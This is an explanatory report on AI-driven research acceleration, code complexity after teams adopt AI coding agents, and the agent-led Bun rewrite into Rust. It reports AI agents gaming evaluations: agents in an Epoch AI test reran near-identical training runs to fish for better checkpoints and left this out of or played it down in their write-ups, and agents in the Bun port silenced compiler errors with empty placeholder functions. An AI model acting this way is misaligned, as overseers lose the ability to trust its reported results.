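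Computing power may also explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This argument is about computing power used for research, whereas METR was confident that faster growth in computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

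Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, with labour including both people and AI. Doubling progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. If a company in the feedback loop could not get more compute, only its labour would grow as its AI improved. In the one-sector equation, λ would then be 0.55, and growth would accelerate only if φ were above 0.45.

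### Tests of AI agents working alone

Epoch AI tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project by having them invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had no prior exposure to the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

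On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. At similar training times, and counting only the parts of its method that followed the rules, Sol achieved 15% of the gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its write-up, and Sol did not mention it at all in its own. A company using such agents would need people to check each result, which would use up some of the time saved.

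Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on rebuilding it after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so carrying out a known idea was still difficult for them.

This was only one task, and the comparison was demanding because papers such as the one on SDPO describe attempts that worked, while many human attempts at new training methods fail. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome in two case studies, in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

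These failures are compatible with faster research at Anthropic, where people can choose the questions and leave much of the programming to AI. As Jones puts it, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If AI made 80% of a researcher's work instantaneous and the other 20% took as long as before, research could become at most five times as fast. The one-sector equation, in which research grows in proportion to AI quality, applies only once AI can do the remaining 20% too.

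Choosing a research direction may be among the last parts of AI research to be automated. According to Newsroom America, companies have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

### Measurements that would decide between the models

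Davidson and colleagues predict explosive growth only after AI has taken over software research, so national growth figures will not settle the question soon. Measurements inside AI companies could provide evidence much earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

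Epoch AI has begun to measure how much of AI research is automated, listing over sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would show how fast the share that still needs people is shrinking, which is the rate that matters most in Jones and Tonetti's model. If a few necessary tasks stayed near 0 while the rest reached 5, that would support the weak-link forecast. If the last tasks were automated as quickly as the first, the condition that Davidson and colleagues place on bottlenecks would look realistic, at least for AI research.

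A company could measure how much research progress depends on computing power by giving similar teams different amounts of it. By Tadepalli's formula, halving a team's compute would cut its progress by about 27%. A much larger loss would mean growth in AI research depends heavily on the supply of chips, while a much smaller one would make an explosion from software alone more plausible. To estimate whether φ + λ is above 1, companies could also compare software progress with the growth of research labour and compute over several years.

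To study parallel research, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The experiment would show how many agents can work together before most of the extra ones duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating it with better coordination software would show how fast that limit rises, which is what distinguishes Trammell's three outcomes.

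The spread of AI progress to other sectors is harder to measure because the results take longer to appear. Chip designers might report within months how much of their work AI does, but they would learn how much the chips had improved only after manufacturing and testing them. AlphaFold's effect on drug discovery, for example, was still hard to detect several years after its release.

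## Code complexity in projects that adopt AI coding agents

Open-source software projects keep a dated public record of every change to their code, so researchers can compare a project's complexity before and after it adopts AI coding tools. In two studies of such projects, total complexity rose by about 40%. In a third study, complexity per function rose by only 3% to 11%, which suggests that much of the rise in total complexity comes from having more code. Agents also often write new versions of functions that a project already has, so the amount of code can grow faster than the number of distinct, useful functions.

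### Two measures of complexity

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, which in simple code is the number of decisions plus one. Cognitive complexity also counts decisions, but adds a penalty when one is nested inside another, because a reader has to keep the outer conditions in mind. The two Python functions below calculate the same delivery charge, which is 50 for paid orders over 20 kg that go abroad and 10 for everything else.

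```python
def charge_nested(order):
    if order.paid:
        if order.weight > 20:
            if order.abroad:
                return 50
    return 10

def charge_flat(order):
    if not order.paid:
        return 10
    if order.weight <= 20:
        return 10
    if not order.abroad:
        return 10
    return 50
```

Each function has three decision points, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The nested version has a cognitive complexity of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the flat version has 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

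Both measures estimate how hard a single function is to follow, but not how strongly functions depend on each other. When researchers add up the scores for a whole project, the total also rises with the amount of code.

Researchers often also count warnings from static analysis tools, which scan code without running it and flag likely bugs, security holes and poor style. Some warnings are false alarms, but a growing number of warnings is a rough sign of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier.

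### Comparing projects before and after adoption

A project that adopts an agent might have been growing quickly anyway. The difference-in-differences method allows for this by comparing its growth with that of similar projects that did not adopt one. If an adopter's total complexity rises from 1,000 points to 1,500 while a similar project's rises from 1,000 to 1,100, the method attributes the extra 400 points to the agent. This is valid only if the two projects would have grown alike without the agent. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the projects grew alike before one adopted it.

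He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*, applied the method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They matched 807 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. The 42% comes from the paper's results table, but its discussion section gives 25%.

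Complexity may have slowed the projects down. In a further model, He and colleagues found that more complex code led to fewer new lines later, but complexity would have had to more than triple to cancel the whole gain. They think developers probably also tried Cursor eagerly, then used it less once it disappointed them. The data cannot confirm this, because a settings file shows that somebody used Cursor but not how much. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools too, so the study measures what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time.

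Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used the same method for agents that work more independently. These agents submit pull requests, which are complete proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The effects depended on whether a project had already been using an AI code editor:

| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI tool found (401 projects) | AI editor already in use (117 projects) |
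|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose by about 39% on average across the two groups, even though only one of them sped up. The agents may not have caused all of this increase. In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before they adopted their first agent. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning.

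### Whole projects and single functions

Both of those studies measured whole projects, whereas Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured complexity per function in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*. Their main analysis covers the 603 projects with a usable record from before adoption, out of 1,888 that had adopted agents such as Cursor or Claude Code. Cognitive complexity per function rose by about 11% in Python code, which they describe as a quarter of the earlier estimate. Cyclomatic complexity per function rose by 3% to 4% across all languages.

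A project's total code complexity can rise by 42% while the average per function rises by 11%. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions with an average complexity score of 5, for a total of 5,000. After adopting an AI coding agent, it has 1,276 functions with an average score of 5.55, for a total of about 7,080. In proportional terms, about 70% of the rise in the total comes from having more functions and 30% from functions being more complex on average.

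This split is only a rough guide to the real studies, which cover different projects and periods. He and colleagues' main model also partly adjusts for the number of lines in each project, so size may explain less of their figure than the example suggests. In a second model, which also adjusted for each project's complexity in the previous month, they found that adoption raised complexity by 9%. This is one month's effect on a whole project, so it isn't directly comparable with the 11% for Python, which is a lasting effect on the average function.

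A developer fixing one function faces code that is slightly harder to read, while a team maintaining the whole project has much more to understand. The higher total complexity is not necessarily bad, because the extra functions may be useful, but none of these studies measured how much useful software the projects gained.

Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in newcomers, whom open-source projects need to replace contributors who leave. Agents might discourage newcomers by doing the easy tasks that beginners start with, or by making the code harder to read. But the number of newcomers did not fall significantly after projects adopted agents, even in groups of projects where functions had become more complex, and they were as likely to stay as before.

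### Agents building on code written by agents

Complexity scores are useful only if they reflect how hard code is to change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this difficulty directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took programming tasks from real projects and emptied the functions involved in each task, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent rewrote the missing code, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's.

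The experiment covered four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the model's success rate was 1.0 to 13.1 percentage points lower when it started from agent-written code. The rate was higher in three combinations and unchanged in one. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an abstract from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, appears to describe the same experiment and gives almost the same range.

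Luck probably explains some of the smaller differences, because each model tried each task only once from each starting point. On one set of 32 tasks, every difference was a single task. The best evidence comes from the largest set, of about 260 tasks, where three models lost 7 to 13 points and GPT-5 gained 0.8.

When a model succeeded from only one of the two starting points, Patel and colleagues found that it was the human code in 64% of cases. Differences in the cyclomatic or cognitive complexity of the starting code did not help predict which one succeeded. Changes the agent had made to how the code checked its inputs or handled errors were a better predictor, and raised the odds in favour of the human code by a factor of 1.83.

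For example, a programmer might write a function that stops with an error when a customer has no address, while an agent's version returns a blank address and carries on. Both pass the existing tests. But a later feature that prints shipping labels might rely on the error, and would print blank labels without it. A language model acting as judge traced about a fifth of the failures the researchers examined to a change of this kind, and most of the failures remain unexplained.

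An experiment with two steps cannot show whether such problems build up over years. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues plan to test this in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) but have no results yet. They will have agents redo changes that people made to established projects before 2021, then compare how fast technical debt grows from release to release in the two versions.

*GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) examines how trends in technical debt changed in 1,091 Python projects after generative AI arrived. Debt in the code itself began to grow faster in small and medium projects but stayed stable in large ones. In the large projects, architectural debt, which concerns the overall structure, fell faster than before, while design debt rose. Other changes in the same period could also have affected these trends, but the mixed results suggest that agents may not affect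 every project in the same way.

### Less reuse of existing code

When several parts of a program need the same calculation, programmers usually put it in one shared function so that they only have to fix or improve it once. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested whether agents do this too. They gave agents 75 series of five tasks in established Python projects. The agents could reuse functions already in the project and functions they had written in earlier tasks.

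| | At first | By the fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant project functions that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| The agent's own relevant functions that it reused | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Series in which the agent had rewritten existing logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The agents nearly always read their own earlier functions, and the instructions listed these functions and encouraged reuse, but the agents still rewrote many of them. The share of tests that passed barely changed, so a team that looked only at test results would not have noticed the rewriting. Ma and colleagues judged reuse against solutions written by another AI model, so an agent that solved a task in a different but sensible way could score badly. They also did not test human programmers.

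In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people, but in only one project. They used a language model to measure how similar each new function was to existing functions, and scored each pull request by its closest match. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153. Across a larger group of projects, reviewers still responded slightly more positively to the agents' work. Huang and colleagues suspect that reviewers are less careful with the agents' code because it looks plausible.

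Neither He et al. nor Agarwal et al. found a significant rise in duplicated lines, but they used a tool that usually reports a duplicate only when at least ten statements in a row match. It would probably miss a new function that does the same thing as an existing one but is written differently.

GitClear, which sells code analytics, has reported much larger shifts across the industry. Its study of 623 million code changes found that duplication was 81% higher than before AI, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). Developers moved existing code to new places 70% less often, and new code made 35% fewer calls to other functions. Code that suppresses errors without fixing their cause was up 47%, which fits the error-handling problem that Patel and colleagues found. These are trends over time with no comparison group, and AI assisted only about a quarter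 of the changes, so AI may not have caused all of the shift. The rise in duplication has also started to slow.

### What falling reuse means for recombination

In models of combinatorial growth, each new item becomes an ingredient for later ones. A function that repeats an existing one adds to the count without adding an ingredient. If 20 of the 100 functions in a library repeat others, the library has 3,160 distinct pairs to combine instead of 4,950. Improvements also spread less, because if five parts of a program each have their own copy of a function instead of sharing one, somebody has to find and correct five copies that may no longer look alike. A project can therefore produce code much faster while its stock of reliable building blocks grows slowly.

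Less code reuse also limits how far a bug spreads, since a bug in a shared function affects everything that uses it, while a bug in one copy affects only the part that uses that copy. As reuse falls, a system therefore has more parts, but those parts can depend less on each other.

Programmers also have less reason to reuse code if an agent can write a small function in seconds, fitted exactly to the job, since they share functions partly to save work. In a sense the agent is still recombining, because it draws on patterns from the code it learned from, but the new function hasn't been through the testing and correction that the existing one has. That may be a minor loss for a function that formats dates in a small app, but it is a serious one for a function that calculates tax or checks passwords.

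### Newer models and maintenance by agents

AI coding tools have improved a lot since some of these studies collected their data. The figures for Cursor end in August 2025, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Ma and colleagues tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and found that all of them reused less of their own code as the tasks went on. But the models differed widely. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused about 85% of its own relevant functions and solved the most tasks, while Qwen3.7-plus reused about 68% and solved the fewest. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also reports that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differ more from each other than from people.

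Better models and tools may therefore fix much of the problem, sometimes simply. Qwen3.7-plus reused only 30% of its own relevant functions when it had no information about its earlier work. Giving it a short list of those functions and encouraging it to use them raised this to 68%. Giving it the complete code instead, without the encouragement, made no difference. Some projects may already be coping well. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no link between AI adoption and declining code quality in open-source projects, but it also found no lasting gain in productivity.

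Another objection is that code that people find hard to read will matter less once agents do the maintenance. The experiment by Patel and colleagues partly supports this, because complexity scores did not predict where agents would fail. But agents still did worse on agent-written code, so giving them the maintenance does not remove the difficulty. CodeScene's *AI Coding Assistants Increase Defect Risk by 30% in Unhealthy Code* (2026) reports that AI assistants are at least 30% more likely to introduce defects when they work on poor code. It is a press release from a company that sells measurements of code quality. Its finding is compatible with the experiment, which compared two working versions of the same few functions and so probably covered a much narrower range of quality.

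Extra code also makes agents more expensive to use. DX (2026), which publishes benchmarks on AI in software engineering, points out that agents have to read a larger codebase repeatedly, and that companies pay each time. It also reports that code is becoming easier to maintain while developers are becoming less confident that their changes won't break anything. These two measures used to move together. They may have diverged because developers can now ask an agent to explain or change code they don't understand well.

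People also still review much of the code, and that work falls on those who know a project best. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the release of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggested code as people typed. Less experienced contributors submitted more code, while the core developers reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer changes of their own. If agents multiply submissions again, review could limit how fast a project improves.

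Some projects may avoid this limit by having people review very little. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a large proportion of the new projects in its sample were built almost entirely by agents. Complexity may hardly matter to the owners of such a project as long as the agents can keep it working. But if the agents get stuck, the project may have nobody who knows the code well enough to repair it, and the owners would have to hope another agent could rewrite it.

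## The Bun rewrite and whether AI can remove complexity

AI agents can now replace a large program in days, so engineers have less reason to keep patching old software instead of rewriting it. In May 2026, an engineer at Anthropic used agents to translate Bun, a popular tool for programmers, into another programming language in 11 days. The new version makes a common and serious kind of bug much less likely, but it is probably no smaller than the old one. Faster rewriting may also tempt people to build larger systems, or to depend on AI models for repairs they can no longer make themselves.

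### Memory bugs and the rule against rewrites

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, using Zig, a language that gives programmers close control over memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun now has over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the Rust rewrite. Most of the figures therefore come from a company that owns Bun and sells the AI.

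Programs reserve memory while they need it and free it afterwards. A program that fails to free memory gradually uses up the computer's supply, which is called a leak. One that uses memory after freeing it, or frees it twice, can crash or corrupt its data. JavaScript frees memory automatically, but Zig programmers have to write the code that frees it. Bun mixes the two, so its developers had to work out when each piece of memory was safe to free. They ran their tests with a tool that detects memory errors, but leaks and crashes kept appearing.

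Sumner considered strict project rules for managing memory, which reviewers would have had to enforce, but Rust offered a more reliable method. In Rust, every piece of memory has an owner, and the program frees the memory automatically when the owner goes out of use. The compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, rejects code that would use the memory after it is freed.

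Moving to Rust meant a rewrite, which programmers had long advised against. In 2000, Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make, and gave the browser company Netscape as an example. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) retells the story. One problem is that the old program keeps changing. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, describes a typical rewrite that should take nine months. By then the old program has new features to copy, so the rewrite takes about 18 months, even with luck and a two-month ban on new features. Sumner thought rewriting Bun would take three engineers a year, with no other improvements in the meantime, and says the team would never have done it.

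### How the agents translated Bun

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of memory had to last. After a trial on three files, Sumner had agents translate all 1,448, with up to 64 running at once. Within minutes they were disrupting each other's unfinished work, so he banned the commands responsible. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute.

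None of this code worked at first, and the compiler later reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner responded by changing the agents' instructions and generally avoided correcting the code by hand.

Two separate agents reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a C library. Rust freed the block immediately, while the library still needed it, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The Rust compiler had accepted this code, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake.

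The project also had an unusually good set of tests. They were in TypeScript, a third language, and tested Bun's behaviour from outside, so they worked equally well on both versions. On Linux, over 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. At first 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the port on May 14, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none deleted or skipped.

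The AI use before the merge would have cost a customer about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original code. This figure leaves out Sumner's own time and all work after the merge. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, still called it "an incredible deal".

The developers later found 19 regressions, things that worked before the port but broke after it, and have fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one internal check also added a file to a list. Zig ran the check in every version, but Rust removed it from the version for users, so the file was never added and page updates sometimes failed. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

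Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy.

### What became simpler

The published line counts do not measure the same thing:

| Count | Lines | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Zig code before the port | 535,496 | No comments |
| Lines added by the port | 1,009,272 | Every added line, including comments |
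| Rust code in July | about 780,000 | Sumner does not say whether comments count |

Comparing the first two figures is misleading because it suggests that Bun nearly doubled in size. The July figure is 46% higher than the Zig figure, but if about 31% of the Rust lines were comments, the two versions would be about the same size. Either way, there is no sign that the port reduced the amount of code, and Sumner did not intend it to. He kept Bun's structure so that the team would still recognise it.

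The rewrite made the connections between Bun's parts clearer. The Zig code formed a single unit, while the Rust code is split into about 100 packages that cannot depend on each other in a circle, so a programmer can more easily see which packages a change might affect. But Bun still relies on large outside libraries written in C and C++, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser.

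The main gain is easier maintenance. Programmers no longer have to remember to write clean-up code in most places, and the compiler catches many of the mistakes they used to look for themselves. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the last Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB. By July, the new version had fixed 128 bugs from the old one.

These protections are weaker in "unsafe" code, where programmers can use memory in ways the compiler doesn't check. About 4% of the Rust code is unsafe, mostly in single lines that interact with C or C++. A mistake there can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses, so the other 96% is not completely protected. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the port, found over 14,000 unsafe places still to be dealt with in its last phase. Sumner counted about 13,000 in July, which suggests slow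 progress if both counts used the same method.

### Objections from Zig's creator and other engineers

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, admits he did not expect AI to succeed at the port. But in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) blames Bun's bugs mainly on rushed work and says the team could have fixed them by spending more time. He points to TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig whose developers took that time.

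Kelley also asks how tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be good enough to check a million lines that nobody had reviewed. This is partly unfair, because agents reviewed every line and Sumner read much of the code himself. The tests also didn't need to find every bug, only to check that the new version behaved like the old one. But they didn't cover every situation, as the 19 regressions show.

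Developers can test a port more strictly. Ladybird, a new web browser, moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. Its developers required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output and reported no regressions, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February. Bun is much larger and does many more things, so an exact comparison would be harder.

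Kelley points out that some of Bun's improvements did not require Rust. By July, the Linux version had shrunk by 18 MB, but only 6.8 MB came from the initial rewrite. Most of the rest came from removing unused data and merging identical code. Sumner attributes even the initial saving largely to Bun's earlier overuse of one Zig feature, which Kelley says his team had warned about for years.

Kelley also wants to know how long the Rust version takes to compile. Zig's own compiler, which has about 600,000 lines, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds after a small change. Anthropic (2026) mentions in a guide to such projects that compiling Bun's Rust code took minutes, which is why Sumner didn't let agents compile it while they were translating. Slow compilation can slow every later repair, whether a person or an AI makes it.

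A participant in the thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* on Ziggit, a forum for Zig programmers, argued that the money had bought more technical debt. They said a traditional rewrite would have produced natural Rust code, while Bun now has Zig code in Rust form, which the team must still pay to improve. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a reply to Kelley, praises the port as careful engineering in which AI multiplied what one engineer could do. Both views are reasonable, because the port was done carefully but was the first stage of a longer job.

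### GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's agent-written product

GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a move from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust that would have been impractical before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team replaced the old code piece by piece, with people reviewing the changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

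*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how another Microsoft team moved a live system to Rust, this time from Python.

Starting from an empty project, an OpenAI team that grew from three engineers to seven built an internal product over five months without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) estimates in *Harness engineering* that this took a tenth of the usual time.

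| | Bun | Copilot | OpenAI's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of project | Translation | Translation | New product |
| Lines of code | about 780,000 | over 800,000 | about 1 million |
| Time | 11 days | 14.5 weeks | 5 months |
| Changes merged | 1 | 128 | about 1,500 |
| Average lines per change | about 1 million | about 6,000 | about 700 |

The last row is a rough calculation, since changes can replace earlier lines. Even 6,000 lines are hard for a person to review closely, so GitHub probably relied heavily on automated tests as well.

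OpenAI's agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, and the bad ones accumulated. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday, or 20% of their week, clearing up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote a set of rules and had agents regularly scan the code for violations. The agents grade the quality of each area and propose small corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Agents often write new functions when they could use shared ones, so one rule requires them to use the shared ones.

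The engineers also limited which parts may depend on each other. Each area of the product has a fixed order of layers, from basic data types to the screens people see, and an automatic check rejects code that breaks the order. These rules keep complexity down as the product grows, but the code still needs continual cleanup. Lopopolo does not know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

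### How AI could simplify technology

Engineers have often added to old systems because replacing them was too expensive. *The power of demolition* argues that AI makes it practical to rebuild an ageing product from scratch. At Anthropic, Mike Krieger moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Compiling the tool used to take about eight minutes for each type of computer and now takes about two seconds. The team could also retire a separate system for releasing it.

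Rewrites as smooth as these may be uncommon. The Pragmatic Engineer lists three conditions: an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely good set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Many old systems in banks and governments lack the first two. Microsoft aims for one engineer to rewrite a million lines in a month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen considers it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise systems of several million lines within months. Krieger's project offers a partial solution to missing tests. He had Claude compare the old and new versions in seven realistic situations, then design further tests and run them overnight.

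AI can also help merge duplicate systems. GitHub now lets companies build their own tools on the software behind Copilot, so they don't have to assemble a separate agent system for each one (GitHub, 2026). This saves work, but a fault in the shared software can affect every tool built on it.

A third way to simplify a system is to replace an awkward dependency. Cloudflare, which hosts websites, had relied on a patched-together method of running Next.js, a popular framework for building them. Its AI agents rebuilt the framework from scratch, and Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* reports that the result is smaller and faster. Cloudflare will probably have to maintain the new version, though, and copy later changes to Next.js to keep it compatible.

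AI could also translate between incompatible formats. Ten hospitals with different record systems would need 90 converters for each to send records directly to all the others. An AI agent could write these converters, or help the hospitals agree on a common format, which would need only 20. Either way, the converters would be ordinary code that people could test and keep. If a language model instead translated each record as it arrived, the hospitals would need no converters, but the model's mistakes might vary from one record to the next and be harder to trace.

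### Where the complexity may go

A project can look simpler because its difficult parts have moved into an AI model. Suppose a company replaces 5,000 lines of rules for sorting customer complaints with 20 lines that send each complaint to a language model. But if the model missorts a complaint, nobody can find the faulty rule and correct it.

AI can also hide complexity behind an easier way of working. Danjou's team wanted a single Rust core that programs in several languages could use, which is a real simplification. But Danjou's account is titled *i shipped rust i cant write rust*, and an author who cannot write Rust may need an agent to repair it. Agents can also become unavailable, as Fable did for a time in 2026 because of American export controls, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

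Even real simplification may not last, because people often use more of something when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. If AI cut the cost of maintaining a feature by 60% and a company then tripled the number of features, its total maintenance cost would rise by 20%. The number of pairs of features that could interact would rise about ninefold.

Bun's stable release in August may be an early example. Bun's release notes list new tools for image processing, browser control and scheduled tasks, among others. The program also regained some of its earlier size:

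| Size of Bun | Last Zig version | Rust test version, July | Stable Rust release, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 88.5 MB | 70 MB | 77 MB |
| Windows | 93.9 MB | 76 MB | 84.8 MB |

On Macs, where the initial rewrite had saved 5.5 MB, the August release was up to 1 MB larger than the last Zig version. The new features are a likely cause, though this is not in the release notes. Users may well prefer a larger program that does more.

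AI can also make duplication more attractive by reducing the work of writing code. Engineer's Codex reports that Shopify is replacing the shared code of its mobile apps with separate versions for iPhone and Android. Maintaining two versions used to take much more work than sharing one, but agents have reduced the difference. Programmers' tools are also growing to handle larger changes. GitHub rebuilt part of its Copilot app so that it could open a million-line pull request, according to an account linked from its article *How to choose the next safe step in application modernization*.

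### Telling removal from concealment

A few observations could show whether a project has removed complexity or only hidden it:

| Observation | If AI removed complexity | If AI hid complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The old system | The company shuts it down | It keeps running behind the new one |
| Size for the same features, including outside libraries and AI models | Falls | Falls only in the project's own code |
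| Repairs without AI | As fast as before, or faster | Slower, or impossible |
| Serious failures over several years | Become rarer | Change in kind, or become harder to trace |

To account for the rebound effect, researchers would also need to track both complexity per feature and total complexity. If complexity per feature fell while total complexity rose, AI would have simplified each feature and people would have responded by building more of them.

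Bun does well on the first observation, since its developers have stopped releasing the Zig version. The evidence on size is unclear, and it is too early to judge long-term failures. Bun's developers could plant the same faults in both versions and time how long engineers who know both languages take to repair them, with and without AI. If the Rust version were quicker to repair only with AI, much of the apparent simplification would depend on the model.

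## The 2010 flash crash, shared cryptography and failure in connected systems

Connections between systems can turn a small failure into a large one. On May 6, 2010, trading programs reacting to each other helped push the Dow Jones share index down nearly 1,000 points, with most of the fall happening within minutes. In December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that many systems share, though it saw no immediate and widespread threat. AI could make both kinds of failure more likely, by adding fast trading programs that behave alike and by finding flaws in parts that almost everyone uses. The harm would depend largely on whether people could contain and repair the damage.

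### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear if parts affect each other in an expected and visible order, and complex if they do so in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is loose if people have time to stop or improvise, and tight if they do not.

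| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Post offices, most factories | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, space missions |

Perrow expected serious accidents mainly in the bottom right corner. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but their valves were closed. A relief valve then stuck open, but the control room indicator showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position, so the valve appeared to have closed. Nobody had planned for this combination of faults. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

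Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into a system, not because they are frequent. Safety devices may not prevent them, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents, partly because staff train constantly and anyone who sees a problem can stop the work. Perrow's theory is therefore a better guide to where to expect this kind of accident than to how often.

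### Twenty minutes on May 6, 2010

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about European debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

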